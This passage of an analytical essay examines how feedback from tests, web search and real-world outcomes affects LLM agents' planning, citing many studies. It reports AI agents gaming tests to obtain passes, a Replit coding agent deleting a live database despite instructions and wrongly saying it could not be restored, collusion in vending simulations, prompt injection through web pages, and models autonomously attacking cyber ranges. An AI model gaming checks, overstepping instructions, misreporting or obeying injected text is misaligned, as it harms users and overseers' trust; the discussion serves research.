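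A pass obtained this way would have been no evidence of whether the agents could do their assigned tasks. Premise 4 is that feedback lets composite systems escape the model's limits. Gamed passes can support that premise for the task of getting a pass, but not for the intended task. The agents worked towards a pass for days, through many steps that nobody had planned for them, and used what they learned along the way. METR reports that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so the incident is better evidence of what a large group of agents can do by sharing results than of how well any one model plans.

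## Search results as evidence

A web search returns text that other people or models have written, so a search result is a kind of testimony. Its value depends on who wrote the page, whether they copied it from somewhere else, and whether the agent reads it correctly. A test suite, by contrast, at least runs the agent's program, even if the agent has found a way to cheat.

### Checking one claim

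Suppose an agent is planning a Sunday trip to an island in October. It has written that the last ferry back leaves at 17:30 and costs €12. To check this sentence, it might go through five steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Separates the departure time from the price | Whether each part keeps its conditions, such as "on Sundays in October" |
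| Query | Searches for the ferry's Sunday timetable | Which words would find a page that proves the claim wrong |
| Read | Opens the operator's timetable, a tourist site and a travel blog | Which pages to open, and which column of the timetable applies |
| Compare | Finds 17:30 on the first two pages and 16:45 on the blog | Whether all three describe the same ferry and season |
| Decide | Accepts 17:30 | Whether the operator outweighs the blog, and whether to keep searching |

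The search engine ranks the pages and their authors supply the text, but in every row the language model decides whether the claim is true. If 17:30 applies only in summer and the model overlooks this, it accepts a false claim even though the operator's page was accurate. The search took little effort, as premise 2 requires, but the verdict wasn't independent of the model.

### Early evidence that searching helps

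Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, compared self-correction with and without a search engine. The models are long out of date, but few experiments separate the two so clearly. ChatGPT answered 500 questions from each of three sets, criticised its answers and revised them up to three times. In one version it could search Google, and in the other it had to generate the evidence itself. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key:

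| Question set | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search | With search, revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.3% |

Search helped more than reflection alone on all three sets. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to choose which answers the model should revise. Comparing it with the previous column shows how often the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On AmbigNQ, searching led the model to correct about 89 wrong answers and make about 38 correct ones wrong.

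The gain may have come partly from the search supplying the right answers rather than from better checking, because a page that shows an answer is wrong often contains the right one too.

SAFE, a fact-checking system from 2024, automates the steps in the ferry example. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits a long answer into facts, searches the web for each one and judges whether the results support it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that SAFE agreed with the majority of three people on 84.48% of the facts. A simpler system that made one search per fact instead of five agreed on 89.31%, possibly because the extra results distracted SAFE's model. These rates don't show which mistakes the systems made. If 85% of the facts were true, a checker that accepted every fact would have done about as well as SAFE.

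### Questions with checkable answers

Search works best as a check when the question lists the conditions its answer must meet. BrowseComp, a benchmark Wei cites as an example of easy checking, has 1,266 questions of this kind. One asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a famous record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub, among other clues. Anyone with a candidate answer can look up each clue.

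Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, tested GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, on 100 BrowseComp questions. It used about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. The checker was the same model with different instructions. Taking the most common of eight answers gave 35.7% accuracy. Weighting the votes by the checker's scores raised accuracy to 45% and took about 100 more calls. Making further attempts without the checker raised it only to 40.8%, with about 560 extra calls.

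This is good evidence for premise 3, even with a language model as the verifier. But GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts for 67% of the questions, so a better verifier could have picked out many more correct answers.

Checking evidence isn't always quick. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), student annotators spent over 400 hours verifying the evidence for 1,005 questions, or about 24 minutes per question. They spent some of that time looking for missing evidence, but could still confirm only 830 questions. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of these 830 correctly when given all the evidence, compared with 35.4% when it had to search for the evidence with the best search tool tested. The model usually read the evidence correctly but often failed to find it.

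### Citations that don't support the claim

Research agents usually attach links to the claims in their reports. A link is useful as evidence only if the page exists and supports the claim.

Software can check whether a cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 links from ten models and agents. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never worked. The researchers then gave three models a link checker to use while writing. The share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three models (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1), although the checker couldn't classify 10–20% of the links. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

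Checking whether a cited page supports the claim is harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) extracted the cited sentences from models' reports, downloaded the pages and had a language model compare the two. For the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

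The method probably exaggerates the problem. If a passage has a single link at the end, the software applies that link to every uncited sentence before it, including any the link wasn't meant to support. But *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range of 40–80% across commercial research tools. It also used a language model as the judge, and the judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). *ReportBench* (2025) gives OpenAI's Deep Research 78.87%, near the top of this range. None of these tests includes models released since summer 2026, which may do better.

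Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced the errors in three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In one system, the agent that summarised single pages made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, while the agent that wrote the chapters made mistakes in 61.6%. In another, most of the errors in the final reports began with the agent that put the reports together. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its notes didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. So these systems often handled single pages well but made unsupported or poorly cited statements when they combined several.

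An agent asked to review its report can remove all the evidence from it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports that 68% of the versions the research agent Sonar DR wrote after reflecting on its work contained no citations.

### Five pages or one

If several pages support a claim, the agent also has to judge how strongly their agreement supports it. Suppose five pages say that a ferry leaves at 17:30, pages like these are right 80% of the time, and the agent starts at even odds. If the pages are independent, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Five pages give odds of 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if all five copied the same source, they count as one page, and the probability is 80%.

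Most cases are somewhere in between. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes an approximate correction by Wu, which counts each of m pages with a common origin as this fraction of an independent page:

1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here ρ runs from 0 for unrelated pages to 1 for exact copies. With ρ at 0.5, the five ferry pages count as about 1.7 independent pages, which gives odds of 10 to 1. Even a thousand such pages would count as slightly fewer than two independent ones.

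An agent can't apply the formula unless it knows which pages share an origin. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 news articles from 2017–2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Their software linked 92% of lightly edited copies to the original, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

They also tested whether models count copies as confirmation. Each model read reports containing lies about invented people, so it had no knowledge of its own to go on. The table shows how many of the 80 lies it accepted:

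| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as strong confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase could be chance, but it accepted nothing when given the note, although it had believed 64% of the lies after one report. Three reports that share a source should still count as one. When Gemini could also answer "unsure", it did so for every lie that came with the note, which is more sensible.

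These models are small or old, but the problem also appears in a commercial product. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that went back to one source. Under the Cochrane Handbook, medical reviewers should link all the reports of one study and treat the study as the unit of evidence, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026).

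The model's beliefs can also be correlated with the pages, since it learned from much of the same web. If its training text included an old timetable, finding that timetable online adds little evidence, but the model may be especially likely to accept it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's error more often when it matched a wrong answer they already found plausible.

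### Misleading pages

A single false page can outweigh many accurate ones. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 questions that they could answer only by combining several records. One asked which supplier had a valid safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking page that directly stated a wrong answer, such as a trade review naming a different supplier, and left all the accurate records in place:

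| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

In the runs that the researchers analysed, GPT-5.4 always found at least one accurate record, but the false page cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. It could usually resolve the conflict when given all the records at once, answering 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the false page. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its score from 12 to 28, and an instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67. The second instruction was written for this particular trick, so it may not work as well against others.

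The test makes the false answer unusually attractive because no accurate page states the right one. When the researchers replaced some of the records with an accurate report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right. Outright misinformation also seems rare in ordinary searches, where outdated information is a more likely problem. Annotators for *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) found misinformation in only 5 of 458 sets of search results, though 65% of the sets contained opposing opinions, outdated facts or other differences that the model had to reconcile.

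Somebody who wants to mislead an agent can try to do it through search results, because anyone can publish a web page, whereas outsiders usually can't edit a project's tests. The page might contain false claims, or instructions addressed to the agent, such as to ignore other sources. A language model receives the page and the user's request as text in the same prompt, so it may follow the page instead of the user. A second model checking its work can be misled by the same text if it reads the same page. Developers can restrict what an agent may do after reading an untrusted page, which limits the damage but doesn't help the agent find out what is true.

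### Facts in a plan and the plan itself

Suppose the agent finds the winter timetable and corrects the last ferry's departure to 16:45. It also confirms that the island's museum closes at 16:00 and that the walk from there to the quay takes an hour. It plans for the traveller to stay in the museum until closing and then catch the last ferry. All three facts are correct, but the traveller reaches the quay at 17:00, 15 minutes after the ferry has left.

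Searching for any one of these facts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it comes from how the steps interact, as in the three-block tower. Probably nobody has written a page about this exact plan. For a popular trip, the agent might find an itinerary that somebody has tried, but changing one stop could make it fail.

The same is true of plans that use software. An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another. An agent can confirm from the API's documentation that one command exports customer records and another deletes them, but the documentation won't show that the agent's plan deletes the records before exporting them. The documentation may also be out of date, so calling the API in a test account is a better check of what each command does.

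A search can still supply the facts that another verifier needs. The critics in Kambhampati's travel system worked this way, checking each plan against data about flights, rooms and prices. Given the closing time, the length of the walk and the winter timetable, a simple program that adds up times would reject the ferry plan, but it would approve the plan if it had the summer timetable instead.

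## Real-world outcomes that come late or cannot be undone

Taking the trip tests the whole ferry plan at once, including the interaction that no web page described, and nobody has to write the test. But the traveller discovers the mistake only on the quay, too late to act on it.

Outcomes are the final test of a plan because they don't depend on anyone's description of the problem. But they have serious drawbacks as feedback, because they can arrive months later, vary by chance, have several possible causes, or follow an action that nobody can reverse. Kambhampati and colleagues mention a news story about travel guides taken mostly from language models, which disappointed buyers who had expected usable plans. Those buyers could be sure whether a guide worked only by taking the trip.

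### Where trial and error is enough

An environment is forgiving if the agent can return to the start from any state it can reach. Blocksworld is forgiving, but Sokoban isn't, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

In a forgiving environment, an agent can always get back to the start. If the goal can be reached from there and the number of states is limited, an agent that picks moves at random will eventually reach the goal, and can stop when a signal confirms it. Mistakes only delay the agent. In Sokoban, nothing the agent learns after a bad push will save that attempt, so it has to foresee the problem before it pushes the box.

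This definition is stricter than most agents need, since they only need the goal to stay within reach. A cook who burns a slice of toast can't undo it, but can still make breakfast if there is more bread. But if time and money count as part of the state, hardly any real environment is forgiving, because lost time can't be recovered. Most real tasks allow some mistakes but not an unlimited number.

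### The arithmetic of unrecoverable errors

Suppose each action has a 1% chance of causing an error that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through 100 actions without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs, later feedback may show what went wrong, but the task has still failed. With 1,000 actions, the chance of success falls to about 0.004%.

There are two ways to improve these odds. A check can stop errors before the agent acts, or the operator can make more of the actions reversible:

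| Conditions | Chance of 100 actions with no unrecoverable error |
|---|---|
| 1% risk on every action | 37% |
| A check stops 80% of the errors | 82% |
| A check stops 90% of the errors | 90% |
| No check, but only 10 of the actions are irreversible | 90% |
| A check stops 90% of the errors, and only 10 actions are irreversible | 99% |

These figures apply when every action carries the same risk. If half of an agent's tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per action, the average risk is still 1%, but the agent gets through 57% of its tasks. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, apply the same formula to an agent that has to succeed many times in a row, and they warn that changing conditions can make the agent less reliable. They cite τ-bench, a simulation of airline and shop customer service, where agents were much less likely to succeed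 on every repeat of a task than on a single attempt.

### Making actions reversible

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the records of about 400 former customers. Several precautions could keep a mistake from becoming permanent:

| Precaution | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run, which lists the changes without making them | The list contains 40,000 records instead of 400 | Nobody reads the list |
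| Staging copy, a duplicate of the system for testing | The deletion breaks the billing program in the copy, not in the live system | The copy lacks something the live system has |
| Backup | The company restores the records | The backup is out of date, or the agent deletes it too |
| Simulator | The agent can practise on things that nobody can copy, such as customers | The simulated customers behave differently from real ones |

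A person can also approve each action. Willison says coding agents might accidentally delete the wrong files or clear a production database, which a live service depends on. But he doubts that constant requests for approval would prevent such accidents, because people get tired of them and click "OK".

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he didn't rely on that claim and restored the data himself from a backup. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

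A staging copy can reproduce a database exactly, but not the people who use it. Zhu and Cai point out that the copies of websites in agent benchmarks leave out the people an action would affect, changes to terms of service, and account recovery. Restoring a database doesn't take back the emails an agent has sent to customers.

Simulators of people are harder to get right. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) built one from six months of a vending-machine company's sales records and tested its demand model on eight weeks of held-back sales from 67 machines. The model's prediction of total sales was within 0.7% of the real figure, but its errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47% of sales. Repeating each machine's average for the previous four weeks gave errors of 56%. Some of the 47% is chance variation that no simulator could predict.

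Shi and colleagues chose their own settings for how customers in the simulator respond to prices, and didn't test them against real sales. An agent that finds a very profitable price in this simulator may only have found a mistake in the settings. This becomes more likely the harder the agent searches for the best price, just as a longer search for passing programs can favour those that exploit the tests.

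### Looking for reasons not to act

An agent can't rehearse everything, but it can look around before it acts, because reading a message usually changes nothing. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, tested a method based on this. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The method would work like this:

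1. **Propose:** The agent writes code that requests an equal share from everyone on the invitation, but doesn't run it yet.
2. **Expect:** It writes down what the code should achieve, which is that everyone who attended pays an equal share.
3. **Suspect:** It lists specific ways in which the code could be wrong, such as that somebody on the invitation didn't come. It has to finish the list before it looks anything up.
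4. **Test:** It looks for evidence with actions that change nothing, and finds a message in which one guest cancelled.
5. **Decide:** Because the evidence confirms a suspicion, the agent drops the code and writes a new version. If no suspicion had held up, it would have run the original.

The researchers compared this method with ReAct, which acts without such a check, and with ACCORD, which looks for evidence that an action's requirements hold. ACCORD might confirm the bill and the invitation and never look for a cancellation. The tests used AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps, and an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. On the 417 hardest tasks, the success rates were:

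| Method | With extended reasoning | Without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Conjecture and refutation | 84.7% | 81.5% |

ACCORD's code wasn't public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it. Its creators had reported 69.8% on these tasks, still well below 84.7%.

Oh and colleagues attribute the gain to looking for evidence against an action instead of for it. Their breakdown suggests this is only part of the explanation, because looking for evidence against the action added 5.6 points when the agent wrote down its concerns beforehand but only 0.1 when it didn't. Writing them down seems to matter because it stops the agent from raising only the concerns it expects to dismiss.

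With extended reasoning, the method reduced failures from 41.6% to 15.3%. If a check removed the same proportion of unrecoverable errors, an agent with a 1% risk of such an error per action would have about a 69% chance of completing 100 actions without one, up from 37%. That would be a large improvement, but still not enough for an agent with access to somebody's bank account. The estimate is rough because most AppWorld failures aren't unrecoverable errors. The most common error was leaving out a required change, which is hard for the method to catch because the agent never proposes an action to check.

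Irreversible actions pose a more serious problem. If the agent can't settle a suspicion without acting, the method lets the action go ahead. This is reasonable when an action might fail because of a network fault, since the agent can try again. But if the action can't be reversed, an unsettled suspicion may be a good reason to ask a person first. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent could ask the user about an ambiguous request when the same suspicion keeps coming back.

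The check also took a lot of computing. On three of the four models tested, the method completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as ReAct but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computing. The extra computing may be worthwhile for a purchase or a deletion.

### Robots

Physical actions are often harder to reverse than changes to files, and a robot's information about its surroundings can become outdated within seconds. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to control a wheeled robot with one arm. The model chose from a fixed set of skills, such as driving, looking, picking up and placing, and other software worked out the movements.

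When a user asked for "any tool I can use to screw with", o3 chose a screwdriver over a power drill, although it had been warned in its instructions that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The user pressed the emergency stop to keep the arm from hitting the table. The agent waited, accepted the user's preference for the drill and picked it up. In another test, a cable on the arm became too tight and triggered the stop. Both tasks could continue because the user in the first case and a safety mechanism in the second stopped the arm before it did any damage.

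The robot also sometimes put objects down without checking that the table had free space. In a long task, it placed a box after relying on an old view of the table. The placement succeeded because there was still plenty of room, so an agent learning only from that outcome would have no reason to look more carefully next time.

In one task that required foresight, the robot had to carry a box containing a multimeter to another table, but looking at that table while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out. The robot inspected the table first, then fetched the box. Its instructions had described this restriction, so the test shows that the model could plan around a known danger but leaves open whether it could discover one. Lima and colleagues report no success rates for any of the tasks.

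Agents also need to respond to feedback quickly. In a simulated test with a farm robot, the agent checked for events only between actions, so it could keep driving away from the charger after its battery had run low. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished four programming tasks with a robot dog in less than ten minutes, compared with 181 and 361 minutes for two human teams. But it couldn't get the dog to nudge a beach ball back to its starting place, which needs constant small corrections. The human teams' programs also failed at this, although people managed it with a hand controller. A missed nudge is easy to recover from, but the program had to notice each error and respond before the ball rolled further off course.

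### Running a business

Weekly sales give a shop regular feedback, but the feedback is noisy. Suppose a vending machine sells an average of 100 items a week, with a standard deviation (the typical variation) of 20, and a new price raises the average to 105. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, the owner would need about 250 weeks of sales at each price. With 20 identical machines, ten at each price, the test would still take about 25 weeks.

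Shi and colleagues' agents each had 20 simulated machines and about 26 weeks. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan, ordered stock that took three days to arrive and paid for every visit to refill a machine. The researchers compared the agents with a program that followed standard stock-control rules and used no language model:

| Operator | Final assets, in thousands of yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
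| Stock-control program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All 15 runs made money, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs. But in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. Stock and outside conditions had changed by then, so the slower growth doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

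GLM-5.3-Flash once sent out four orders for a product when the warehouse held too few units to fill any of them. The simulator rejected all four, and the agent corrected the problem at once. Five days later, it sent the same four orders again. The feedback was immediate and accurate, but the agent used it only to fix that day's orders and did not change how it ordered.

Sales figures also depend on the agent's earlier choices. An out-of-stock product has no sales, however many customers wanted it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines completely empty about a quarter of the time. An agent that treats low sales as a sign of low demand may order even less.

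Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes an earlier case of a delay causing trouble. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to stock its vending machine with orders that hadn't arrived. It mistook the resulting errors for a system failure, sent emails about an emergency and declared the business closed.

Newer models do much better at this kind of simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds failed deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000. In a later test with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The headline reports collusion, but a bank balance doesn't show whether a seller agreed prices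 with its rivals.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested Claude in a real shop in the company's offices. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost. In the second phase, few weeks ended in a loss. By then Anthropic had upgraded the model, changed its instructions and given it better tools, and staff had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts, so the profits alone can't show which of these changes helped.

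Anthropic thinks that one of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it committed itself by giving a customer a quote. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that it shared many of the first agent's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Both were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A profit on the onions would not have revealed that the contract was illegal. People still approved the shop's purchases, so the results don't show how the agent would have done with full control of the money.

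In another experiment, with more at stake, the owners of Andon Market gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders, including candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The shop can sell surplus candles at a discount, but it will be harder to get out of the lease if the first year's sales are poor.

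### Open-ended research

A research finding's real outcome may take years to appear, because other people have to test the finding and build on it. Researchers use peer review as an earlier signal, but it is noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

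Kirgis and colleagues wanted a better-informed verdict, so they gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade its attempts to answer them. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra money for experiments. It did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, with little human help beyond a software fix, a deadline extension and a request to make the writing clearer. The original authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

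The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It began with ambitious hypotheses, as the human researchers had, then dropped them after tests that were too small to be conclusive. Neither agent started again, although nothing irreversible had happened and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

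The agents also had plenty of feedback. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms often matched those the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing the research. When one outside AI reviewer was more positive than the others, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

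This result challenges premise 3, that a good verifier can make up for an unreliable generator. The criticism was mostly right and arrived in time, but the agents didn't produce a better study for the reviewer to accept. However, the reviewer may not have been a good verifier. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Neither test shows how newer models would do.

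### Predicted outcomes

When real outcomes are slow or dangerous, a model can learn to predict them. Zhu and Cai describe V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could predict the effects of a robot arm's movements well enough to plan simple tasks in two laboratories. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates environments that respond to a user's actions, but they stay consistent for only a few minutes. Neither result is evidence that a model could predict a year of trading.

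A predictor can still help an agent choose between plans, as long as nobody takes its forecasts at face value. Suppose the profits of 100 possible plans vary with a standard deviation of €1,000, and the predictor's errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the plan with the best forecast will look about €3,500 better than a typical plan but turn out only about €1,800 better. About half of the apparent advantage is error, because choosing the highest forecast favours plans that the predictor overrates as well as plans that are good.

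For an irreversible action, the size of the worst error may matter more than the average error. A predictor is likely to be least reliable about situations that were rare in its training data, and disasters are usually rare. Oh and colleagues note that a learned model of the environment gives predictions rather than observations, and their own method relies on observations of the actual environment instead. Those can reveal that a dinner invitation was cancelled if the cancellation is already in somebody's messages, but not how customers will respond next year to a price that nobody has tried.

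Developers also need real outcomes to train a predictor and measure how often it is wrong. A robot arm can produce thousands of outcomes in a day, but a business plan that takes a year to carry out produces only one. Developers therefore often have the least data for tasks where a substitute for real outcomes would be most useful.

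## How much of the safety reassurance survives

An agent carrying out a year-long harmful scheme would get as little feedback as one running a business for a year, because each produces only one final result. But other harmful projects give feedback within seconds. Premise 5, that the limits of the model alone become less reassuring, could therefore hold for only some dangers.

### The reassurance as an argument

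Kambhampati never developed his joke about a rogue GPT-4 into an argument, but a reconstruction might go like this:

1. Projects that could do great harm need working plans.
2. Language models can't make such plans, or tell whether a plan works.
3. So language models pose little danger of this kind.

Kambhampati and colleagues treat the planning limits as a warning rather than a reassurance. In a closing statement about their paper's effect on society, they see no obvious harm in LLM-Modulo "unless of course the plans are aimed at achieving malicious goals".

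This exception undermines step 2. A critic that checks only whether a plan works will approve a harmful plan as readily as a harmless one. If LLM-Modulo works as claimed, it can supply the working plans that the reassurance assumes are unavailable, wherever someone can build the critics.

The reassurance never covered accidents, such as an agent deleting a live database, or people who already have a working plan and want help with one part of it. For other projects, step 1 seems reasonable, so the argument depends on step 2. That step has failed for puzzles with clearly stated rules, but harmful projects rarely come with such rules, so a model would need another source for its verdicts.

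It may also need fewer good plans than an honest user would. Zhu and Cai note that a 50% success rate, the level METR uses for its time horizons, is too low for many real uses. A company can't rely on an accountant who gets half the books wrong, for example. But an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed needs only one attempt to succeed.

How much feedback helps with such projects depends on how soon verdicts come and what a failure costs:

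| | Breaking into networks | Laboratory biology | Long political or commercial schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a useful verdict | Seconds to hours | Days to weeks | Months to years |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Little, unless somebody notices | Materials and working time | Possible exposure of the whole scheme |
| Practising beforehand | On copies of the software | Mostly needs real experiments | Poor, because people are hard to simulate |
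| Trying many things at once | Cheap | Needs more equipment and hands | One exposure can ruin the other attempts |

### Breaking into networks

An attacker can check many steps of a cyberattack against the target itself, so nobody has to write a verifier for them. It is usually clear within seconds whether a password works or an attempt to take control of a machine has succeeded. But this feedback doesn't show whether the machine an attacker has just entered leads anywhere useful, so a long attack still requires the kind of judgement that agents lacked in Blocksworld.

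AISI tests this judgement on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

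In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI says each range requires sustained planning and execution.

These networks had no defenders, and AISI gave the models their first access. The builders had also planted a route to the goal. AISI's next published test was harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy range has stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI took five months to build it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two did:

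| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
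| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. They exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated technical fault cut short.

AISI gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

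These runs are hard to reconcile with step 2. A model recalling plausible plans might be able to follow a planted route that resembles published attacks. This network had no planted route, so the models had to find out which of their ideas worked on it, and they learned this from its responses.

Feedback alone wasn't enough, though. GPT-5.6 Sol could also see how the network responded, and it failed every time. The Astra models apparently made better use of similar information, so a stronger model and a responsive environment both seem necessary. AISI's results don't show how much each contributed, because an agent can't attack an unfamiliar network without observing it.

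OpenAI treats this kind of planning as a danger sign. Under the rules OpenAI applied to Astra, a model reaches the Critical level of cyber risk if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September. Astra could have met only the first condition, so the label alone doesn't show that it can plan an attack, but Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence that it can.

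Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching. An important Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation. Help Net Security also reports that the network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no login details.

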